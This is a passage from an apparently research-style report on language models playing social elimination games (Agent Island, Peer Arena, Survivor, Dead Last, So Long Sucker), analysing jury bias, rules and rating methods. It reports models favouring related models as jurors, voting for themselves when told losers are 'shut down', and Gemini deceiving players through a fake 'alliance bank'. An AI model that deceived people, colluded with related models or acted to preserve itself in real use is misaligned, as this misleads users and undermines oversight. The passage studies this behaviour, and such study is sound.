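|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 61.1% | 15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
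| Google | 41.0% | 10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 40.8% | 7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 49.8% | 3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| Others | 44.8% | 3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |

Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI finalists, but only OpenAI's interval excludes zero. Google's interval is so wide that its effect could be larger than OpenAI's or absent. The 12-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is better supported, because it is about three times its standard error if the two estimates are independent.

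The baselines are a better guide to jury threat than jurors' preference for their own developer's models. Even jurors from other developers chose an OpenAI finalist 61% of the time. If five such jurors voted independently, an OpenAI finalist would win about 70% of its finals and an xAI finalist about 33%. OpenAI's models were therefore dangerous in the final even with no other OpenAI models on the jury, and players who let them get there usually made a mistake.

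One related juror has a modest effect by comparison. If the other four jurors are equally likely to choose either finalist, they split two–two 37.5% of the time, and the related juror's vote decides the game only in those cases. If that juror is 15.7 points more likely to vote for a finalist, the finalist's chance of winning rises by about 6 points. With the pooled figure of 8.3 points, it rises by about 3.

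The comparison could overstate jurors' preference for finalists from their own developer. The jurors who don't share a developer with a finalist include some who share one with its opponent, and these jurors presumably lean the other way. If they make up a fifth of the comparison group and lean just as strongly, an estimate of 8.3 points corresponds to a lean of about 6.9 points relative to a neutral juror.

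Second, when a game includes three OpenAI models, the best of them will tend to reach the final and the other two will tend to end up on the jury. Related jurors would then be most common when the finalist is unusually strong. A single baseline for all OpenAI models doesn't correct for that, but comparing related and unrelated jurors within the same game would, because they judge the same finalist.

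The players have only meaningless labels, so if the preference is real, jurors must be responding to something other than a name. They may like a familiar style, such as the numbered lists and talk of "auditable" rules in the sample game's final speeches. The rewording experiment by Li and colleagues doesn't test this explanation, because all its players were copies of the same model.

Models with similar training may also agree about what counts as good play, so a juror would reward a related model for playing as it would have. This would be a preference for certain conduct, so an unrelated finalist who played the same way should benefit too. A juror could also recognise a related model and favour it deliberately, which would be closer to the usual meaning of favouritism. Or related models may form pacts more easily during the game, so that a juror who seems to favour a model from its own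 developer is really supporting an ally from earlier in the game.

A general preference for similar models is a less convincing explanation, because Claude models presumably resemble each other too, yet Claude jurors showed little or no preference for Claude finalists. To separate the explanations, researchers could rewrite both final speeches in the same plain style and rerun the vote. If the preference disappears, style was probably responsible. They could also show the record to models that had not played, and so had no alliances, and ask them to guess each finalist's developer. If only the models that guessed correctly showed the preference, that would suggest it depends on recognizing the developer.

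### Peer Arena

Peer Arena, an experiment by Oddbit, also has language models vote on which of them should win, but its voters are still competing for the prize. Oddbit's *Game 8df236fb* includes the full prompt. Five models each speak five times in front of the others and then vote in private, and they may vote for themselves. The prompt tells them that only one will survive and that the rest will be "deprecated and shut down".

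In that game, gpt-oss-120b won with three votes, its own and those of GPT-5.1 and MiniMax-M2. Claude 3 Opus and Grok 4 also voted for themselves. The discussion had been friendly throughout, and the players spent most of it designing a system in which all five would work together.

According to the podcast Limitless, the experiment consisted of 298 games between 17 models. Oddbit's *gpt-5.2*, *gpt-5.1* and *claude-haiku-4.5* give results for three of these models, which show how much models differ in their willingness to vote for themselves.

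| Model | Games | Voted for itself | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70 | 66% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 25% | 14% |

An average player would win 20% of games. A model that votes for itself already has one of the five votes, so these win rates don't show whom an impartial jury would choose. GPT-5.2 ranks third on Oddbit's peer rating but eighth on its "humble" rating, which leaves out self-votes.

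The votes for other players are only mixed evidence that models favor models from their own developer. When GPT-5.1 voted for another player, it most often chose GPT-5.2 (eight votes), followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (six). The models that voted most often for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were both Claude models. These counts also depend on which models played together.

Voters in Peer Arena most often praised both GPT models for reliability, and also for qualities such as usefulness and rigour. Nobody had eliminated anyone or broken a pact, so the voters had little else to judge. Peer Arena can show what models admire in each other when they have no grievances, but every juror in an elimination game has already lost.

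### What human juries reward

Human jurors on Survivor have also been eliminated, and they too talk about who deserves to win. *Surviving Surveillance*, an essay on the show, argues that their votes often reflect ideas of merit, and that finalists have to convince the jury that they played the strongest game. That standard would favour R more than the reasons in Mazur's summaries do.

The Game Changers season of *Survivor* shows how a player like R can win. Sarah Lacina joined one group to remove a rival alliance, then betrayed that group and reached the final with Brad Culpepper and Troyzan Robertson. The jurors criticised her for using personal relationships strategically, but praised her control of the game and her social flexibility. She won with seven votes to Culpepper's three. The jurors admired Culpepper's record in the challenges but disliked his condescending manner. Robertson,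 whom they saw as Culpepper's follower, got no votes.

Lacina's win shows that a player can betray others and still win, but the jurors may still have held the betrayals against her. Culpepper had offended people too, and she might have lost to a well-liked opponent over the same criticism. Her win also can't separate the effect of strategy from that of relationships, because jurors gave her credit for both. A finalist can be unappealing to a jury either because it treated people badly or because it seems to have done nothing.

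Larger studies of the show mostly examine who wins the game, which depends on both survival and the jury's decision. *Dynamic Competition Networks* (2018) represented elimination votes in American seasons as networks, with each vote linking the voter to its target. *Centrality in dynamic competition networks* (2019) extended this to 82 international seasons and checked whether the winner had one of the top three or top five scores in the network. A player with a high score may have been good at surviving, popular with the jury, or both. To isolate the jury's decision, a study would have to compare finalists only with each other.

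The same problem affects evidence of bias. *Surviving Racism and Sexism* (O'Mara Kunz, Howell and Beasley, 2023) studied 731 contestants over 40 seasons and found that women were less likely than men to win. But women were also more likely to be the first member of their tribe voted out, and less likely to last until the tribes merged, so fewer women would win even if every jury were fair. APS's *The Tribe Has Spoken* suggests that voters in the tribal stage can excuse a biased vote as an attempt to keep the tribe strong, but can't use that excuse once contestants compete as individuals. Jurors have no tribe to protect either, though they can still describe a biased vote as a judgement of merit.

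Human jurors also have more information than the models do. According to *Surviving Surveillance*, the producers house the last eight to ten eliminated players together near the game and bring them back to watch each later elimination in silence. These jurors can compare stories for days before they vote, so they may well discover that a finalist told two of them different things. Jurors in Agent Island can't talk privately with one another after they leave the game, so a finalist's own account is more likely to go unchallenged.

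## Rules and measurements that change the result

Letting jurors talk to one another could change who wins, and most other rules can also shift results. But researchers have seldom changed one rule while keeping the rest the same, so the best evidence for many of these effects is a comparison between games or an argument about what the rule rewards.

### Seats, rounds and jurors

The three main games with juries differ a good deal in length. Survivor here means the version that He and colleagues built.

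| | Elimination Game | Agent Island | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players at the start | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Finalists | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Elimination votes | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Elimination ballots in a full game | 33 | 25 | 15 |
| Jurors | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Average player's chance of reaching the final | 25% | 29% | 50% |

Players get twice as many rounds in the Elimination Game as in Survivor to make enemies and find out who keeps promises. Half the players in Survivor reach the final no matter how they vote, so reaching it is weaker evidence of skill than in the Elimination Game.

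Longer games may favor different models. In lout332's So Long Sucker experiment, GPT-OSS 120B usually won short games but often lost when extra chips made them longer. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for elimination games with different numbers of seats.

The number of jurors matters mostly because of ties. Six jurors choosing at random between two finalists tie 31% of the time, while five can't tie. Three jurors choosing at random among three finalists produce a three-way tie 22% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, adding a sixth juror to a jury of five doesn't change a favourite's chance of winning. A finalist whom each juror has a 60% chance of choosing wins 68% of finals either way.

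### Private talk and word limits

Private talk lets players plan a vote without warning the target, and lets one player promise the same place in the final to two others. Mazur publishes a second leaderboard for the version of the Elimination Game in which all talk is public. Comparing how votes cluster in the two versions would be more useful than comparing the leaderboards, because a model could keep its rank even if voting blocs disappeared.

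Private messages can also leak. In the Elimination Game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told P2 that P1 had just shared exact copies of their messages about eliminating P5 and P8. If players can quote each other, putting a plan to betray somebody in writing is risky. Unless the engine marks genuine quotations, a player could also invent a quotation.

Discussion widens the measured differences between models, at least in Werewolf. When He and colleagues removed it, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 725 rating points to 232. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without it. A game with little discussion may therefore make models look more alike than a game with a lot of it.

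Word limits affect what kind of deal players can make. The Elimination Game allows each player 80 words in public and then 70, 50 and 30 in private, or 230 words per round. A whole game therefore contains at most about 7,600 words before tie-breaks and closing statements. A 30-word message can name a player and agree to a deal, but it has little room for the exceptions that XTFR and PXBB attached to their pacts in Agent Island. Shorter limits should therefore produce promises with fewer conditions, which researchers can score more easily and players will struggle to explain away. Running the same game with limits of 30 and 300 words would test this.

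Peer Arena restricts content as well as length. The prompt Oddbit published forbids the models to declare or hint at their votes during the discussion. They therefore can't make the open vote calls that players in Survivor and Dead Last relied on, so any agreement on a name has to come from something else, such as a shared opinion of who spoke best.

### Who learns how the votes fell

Secret ballots make a betrayal easier to deny, but how much easier depends on what the engine announces. Players in the Elimination Game seem to learn how many votes each player received, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet remarked that it now had a total of four votes against it.

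Vote counts alone can reveal how players voted. If a player receives no votes, everyone who promised to spare it did so. With three players left, any result other than a tie reveals every ballot, because the eliminated player must have received both of the others' votes. A three–one result with four players left also reveals every ballot. But early in the game, two votes against a player could have come from any two of six or seven rivals.

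If the engine publishes vote counts, a secret ballot protects a disloyal player mainly in the early rounds. An ally voted out at the last elimination will usually join the jury knowing who voted against them. An engine that announces only the eliminated player's name would hide more, and might make late betrayals less risky.

Fully public ballots would let players check every promise and retaliate against the right player. If players voted one at a time, public ballots would also show later voters which side was winning. To measure the effect of secrecy alone, a researcher would need to collect ballots simultaneously in every game and publish them afterwards in only half of the games.

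### Ties and majorities

Ties are common in small groups. If everyone votes at random, two or more players tie for the most votes 26% of the time with four players left and 25% of the time with three. Agent Island breaks ties at random, whereas the Elimination Game holds a second vote. If the tie remains, it compares the players' vote totals from earlier rounds and draws at random only if those are also equal.

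When past votes count, an early vote against a player has a lasting effect even if the player survives it. Suppose four players remain in two loyal pairs, and each pair votes against a member of the other, producing a 2–2 tie. A random draw gives each pair an even chance of losing a member. If cumulative votes break the tie, the player with the most past votes is certain to be eliminated if the other pair targets that player.

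In the worked example with players A, B, C and D, binding promises and a fair coin gave A a 30% chance of winning the game and B a 20% chance. If A had received more votes than C or D in earlier rounds, C and D would vote against A and win the tie, leaving A and B with no chance of winning. B therefore has reason to be wary of a partner whom others have already tried to remove. This tie-break rule also gives players a reason to vote early against a future rival, even when the vote can't eliminate that rival, because it could settle a later tie.

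Dead Last avoids ties by requiring a strict majority, but this means a vote can fail to remove anyone. If players vote at random, a vote removes someone only 4% of the time with six players left, 25% with five and 15% with four. The rate rises and then falls because a majority takes four ballots with six players, but three with either five or four. The opening vote is the least likely to remove anyone, and it is also when players have the least information.

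The commercial version of Dead Last penalises players who vote outside the largest group, which encourages everyone to join the side that seems to be winning. He and colleagues dropped that penalty. They also replaced the original ending, in which two players choose whether to share or steal, with the three-way split. The original ending tempts a finalist to betray its partner, while the new one rewards all three for agreeing. A model that stays loyal near the end of this version may therefore not do so in the commercial one.

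### Memory, names and the wording of the prompt

Players in the Elimination Game can reread their private chats, but players in Agent Island write their own memories and may leave a promise out. A player who breaks a promise is therefore somewhat more likely to have forgotten it in Agent Island than in the Elimination Game.

Memory between games could matter more. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini read ten games of Werewolf that it had played against itself and wrote a strategy guide of over 1,000 words. When its werewolves read the guide, their win rate rose from 37% to 67%. With another guide, which GPT-5-mini wrote from the rules alone, their win rate fell to 18%. That guide recommended "probe votes", in which a player announces a vote to see who defends the target. Werewolves who followed it called such votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the villagers cast 82% of their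 ballots against those werewolves.

Advice that GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-32B wrote after playing other games did not clearly help on average. An elimination game that let players keep notes from earlier games would therefore partly measure whether they had learned useful lessons specific to that game. None of the main rankings allows such notes.

Unlike Agent Island, Peer Arena shows the models' names, and its players speak in the same order in all five rounds. In the game that Oddbit published, Claude 3 Opus spoke first and MiniMax-M2 spoke last. Reputation, speaking position and skill could all have affected the votes, and the vote count doesn't show how much each one mattered. A researcher could separate their effects by rotating the speaking order between games and swapping the displayed names.

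Mentioning Survivor in the prompt may lead models to imitate the show. The closest test of such framing used three hidden-role games, Werewolf, Spyfall and Resistance. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote advice about everyday social life, with no mention of games, and then played with that advice at the start of the prompt. GPT-5-mini's results hardly changed. Qwen3-32B's rating fell by 91 points (95% interval 28 to 163) when it played for the majority. Its rating rose by 56 points when it played for the minority, but that could have been chance. A reference to Survivor might likewise affect one model's play but not another's, so a test of the wording should include several models.

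### Prizes, and what players seem to want

The models in Agent Island have nothing real to win. The higher stakes in Peer Arena and Opper's game exist only as text, and a model may treat them as part of the fiction. Varying the prize's stated size would show whether models respond to it, but not how they would behave with real resources.

Models may also pursue a goal other than the one the researcher scores. In a bargaining game used by He and colleagues, two players repeatedly divide ten tokens, and whoever ends with more tokens wins. If a player rejects an offer, both get nothing. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. GPT-5-mini played as if collecting tokens mattered more than finishing ahead. In an elimination game that awards points for each place, a player like that might settle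 for a safe second place.

Dead Last has the most unusual prize, since the three survivors share 100 points only if they all propose the same split. When He and colleagues removed the discussion, survivors agreed on a split in 2% of finals, down from 40%, and no model won more than 2% of its games.

The way the ratings treat those points may reward a kind of greed that the rules do not. The researchers compare every pair of players in a game, and the higher score wins. If the survivors have to use whole points and eliminated players score zero, a survivor's results against the other five players look like this:

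| Outcome for one survivor | Wins | Ties | Losses | Score, with a tie as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 34 in a 34–33–33 split | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gets 33 in a 34–33–33 split | 3 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Gets 20 in a 40–40–20 split | 3 | 0 | 2 | 60% |
| No agreement | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% |

A survivor who lets another player have the leftover point to reach an agreement loses one point out of 100 in the game but 30 percentage points in the comparison. Under the same assumptions, a final without agreement leaves all six players tied, so it doesn't show which of them played better.

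### When players can pay each other

In most elimination games, a player who wants another's vote can offer in return only a later vote, which it may never cast. Two other games show what can happen when players have something to hand over.

In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants may offer a bribe to the player who decides whether to inspect their bags, and the game engine enforces the payment if the sheriff lets the bag through. As sheriff, GPT-5-mini inspected 20% of bags that came with a bribe and 36% of those that did not, while GPT-4o inspected 29% and 69% respectively. Yet 85% of the merchants who offered bribes were smuggling, against 29% of those who did not. He and colleagues calculate that a sheriff earns more from a bribe than from an inspection, but that a successful smuggler gains even more. Because the game ranks players by their gold, both models were accepting bribes that helped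 a rival. If an elimination game enforced payments in this way, a player in danger of elimination might be able to buy these models' votes.

So Long Sucker has no such enforcement. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in what it called an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and later announced that the bank had closed. The experimenter's post, *So Long Sucker*, argues that this made betrayal feel procedural instead of personal. It also records that Gemini often relied on omission and official-sounding language instead of outright false statements. A count of broken promises could miss some of that behaviour.

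The two games suggest that in an elimination game with money, enforcing payments would affect play as much as the money itself. Players could buy votes without trusting anyone if payments were enforced. Otherwise, an offer to pay is just another promise, and a player who pays first risks not getting the vote.

### Three ways to turn games into a ranking

Agent Island rates players' skill with a Plackett–Luce model, in which a player's chance of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of all players in the game.

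Suppose the seven models below meet in one game. The skills are Murphy's estimates, and they add up to 14.54.

| Model | Skill | Chance of winning this game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 2.86 | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.98 | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 6.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.81 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 0.26 | 1.8% |

If two models with a skill of 0.8 each replaced GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-codex, GPT-5.5's chance of winning would rise to 55%. The formula accounts for opponents' skill, so beating strong opponents raises a model's estimated skill more than beating weak ones.

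The formula also assumes that adding a player lowers everyone else's chance of winning by the same proportion. Elimination games can violate this assumption. In the four-player example, B has a 70% chance of winning if A stays as a shield through the next vote and no chance if A leaves. A stronger rival can therefore help B, which the formula does not allow. Murphy acknowledges that jurors' preference for their own developer's models also violates the assumption.

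The estimates use only which model won each game. A model that loses every final gets the same credit as one that always leaves in the first round. Murphy notes that this makes skill slower to identify, and that the same family of statistical models could use more of each game's result.

The Elimination Game rates models with TrueSkill, which gives each model an average skill and a measure of uncertainty. Both are updated after each game according to the players' finishing order, so a runner-up gains from outlasting the six players below it. Because the order of updates can affect the ratings, Mazur averages the ratings over several random passes through the games.

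He and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry model, which breaks each game into pairs of players and assumes that

chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of *j* − rating of *i*)/400))

GPT-5-mini is rated 1,110 in the two elimination games and GPT-4o is rated 1,013, so GPT-5-mini should finish ahead in about 64% of the games where the two don't tie.

The choice between these methods matters most for players who often come second. For example, two models might each play 70 seven-player games against average opponents. One, called Steady, comes second every time. The other, called Erratic, wins ten games and is eliminated first in the other 60.

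| Measure | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 0% | 14% |
| Plackett–Luce skill from winners only (average opponent = 1) | about 0.08 | about 1 |
| Opponents beaten, using the full finishing order | 83% | 14% |
| Pairs won if only the winner scores and a tie is half a win | 42% | 50% |

Steady is far behind on wins and far ahead on finishing order. TrueSkill would also favour Steady, because it uses the same finishing order as the third row. The last two rows could both come from a Bradley–Terry model. They disagree because the result depends on whether the game gives the losers different scores. A reader who knows only that a ranking uses pairwise comparisons can't tell which of the two language models it would put first.

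If models vote out a rival early as a threat, finishing order ranks it as the weakest player, while a ranking by wins places it level with the other losers. Reporting how often each model reaches the final, and how often it wins once there, would be clearer than either ranking.

### How repeatable the results are

He and colleagues replayed 90 games of Survivor, and the winner changed in 73% of them. With that many games, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%, just below the 83% expected if all six players were equally likely to win.

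A game with a clear favourite could produce that figure, even though it looks like the result of a lottery. If one player wins 46% of the time and the other five win 11% each, two games have the same winner only 27% of the time. A single game of Survivor is therefore poor evidence of who is best, even when one player is much better than the rest. Each model played 54 games, so an average win rate of 17% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Distinguishing a true win rate of 25% from that average would take about 170 games.

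The ranking of the ten models in Survivor and Dead Last combined has a split-half reliability of 0.55. To calculate this, the researchers divided the games randomly into halves, ranked the models separately on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then adjusted the result upwards, because each half contains only half of the data:

reliability of all the games = 2 × agreement between halves ÷ (1 + agreement between halves)

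A reliability of 0.55 implies a correlation of only about 0.38 between the two halves. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.9 would take more than seven times as many games, about 1,800 instead of 240. That should be affordable, since He and colleagues spent about $170 on outside models for their tournament of 4,588 games and ran the open models on their own computers.

They also report a more reassuring check, in which they resampled the results many times. The ranking barely moved in 17 of 18 competitive games, including Survivor, with a typical agreement of at least 0.90 with the original. The exception was Dead Last, at 0.66, plausibly because many of its finals ended without agreement. But resampling reuses the same games, so it can make a ranking look steadier than a fresh set of games would.

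The ranking is least certain in the middle of the table. GPT-5-mini's rating interval lies well above the other models', but the next six models are within 21 rating points of each other, so the best of the six would beat the worst only 53% of the time. The ratings do reflect more than chance, because the median model rates 121 points above a player that moves at random, enough to beat it in about two thirds of comparisons.

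The two elimination games may not measure a distinct skill. If the models' ranking in these games were just their overall ranking across all 18 games plus noise, a reliability of 0.55 would imply a correlation of about 0.74 between the two rankings. The observed correlation is 0.85, so the results give no sign that skill at elimination games differs from skill at social games in general, though data this noisy could easily hide a small effect.

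Agent Island's top place is more secure. Murphy's model gives a 99.8% probability that GPT-5.5 is more skilled than GPT-5.2, but only about 66% that GPT-5.2 is more skilled than GPT-5.3-codex. Models with few games have very wide intervals. GPT-5.4-pro played once and lost, and the interval for its skill runs from 0.02 to 3.35. Its skill estimate of 0.89 mostly reflects the starting assumption that an unknown model has a skill of 1.

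### Changing opponents and ageing models

A model's results depend on its opponents. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models in the tournament but only 37% against copies of GPT-5-mini.

He et al. checked whether this distorts their ratings by rating each model separately against strong, middling and weak opponents. The ratings changed by only eight points on average. But the check pools 18 games, and Survivor and Dead Last make up a small share of them, so it can't rule out that some models do well in elimination games only when a particular kind of rival is present, such as a shield.

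In Agent Island, the pool of opponents also changed. Murphy stopped using some models because they kept losing, cost too much or had unreliable providers, but kept their earlier games in the data. Models that joined after the weakest had been dropped faced stronger opponents, so their raw win rates are not comparable with those of models that joined at the start. The Plackett–Luce estimates correct for this only to the extent that the formula's assumptions hold. A simple check would be to compare two models using only the games both played.

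Weak models can also lose for reasons that have little to do with strategy. Across all 22 games, the engine could not use 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's replies as written and 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's. Most of those errors came from a card-trading game, and without it the figures are 0.05% and 5.9%. An unusable vote counts as an abstention, which may look to a rival like a decision to stay out of a conflict. He et al. also ran the Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the ratings may understate what those models could do.

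None of the three main sets of results includes the strongest models of late 2026. The Elimination Game leaderboard covers models from early 2025. Seven of the ten models in the newer study by He and colleagues are small open models, and two of the other three, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. Agent Island has the most recent models, but its ranking stops in the first half of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes about who is still playing, so results that depend on such mistakes are the most likely to be out of date. It is harder to predict whether newer models would betray allies more or less often.

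Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both of the larger rankings. In the Elimination Game it came fourth of 24, with 0.57 points per game, compared with 0.5 for an average player. In Agent Island it came 28th of 49 and won 22 of 289 games, or about 8%, compared with 14% for an average player. Agent Island had newer opponents, counted only wins, and put private talk before the speeches instead of after them, so we can't tell from the rankings which of these changes hurt it. Scoring both sets of logs the same way would remove one of these differences.
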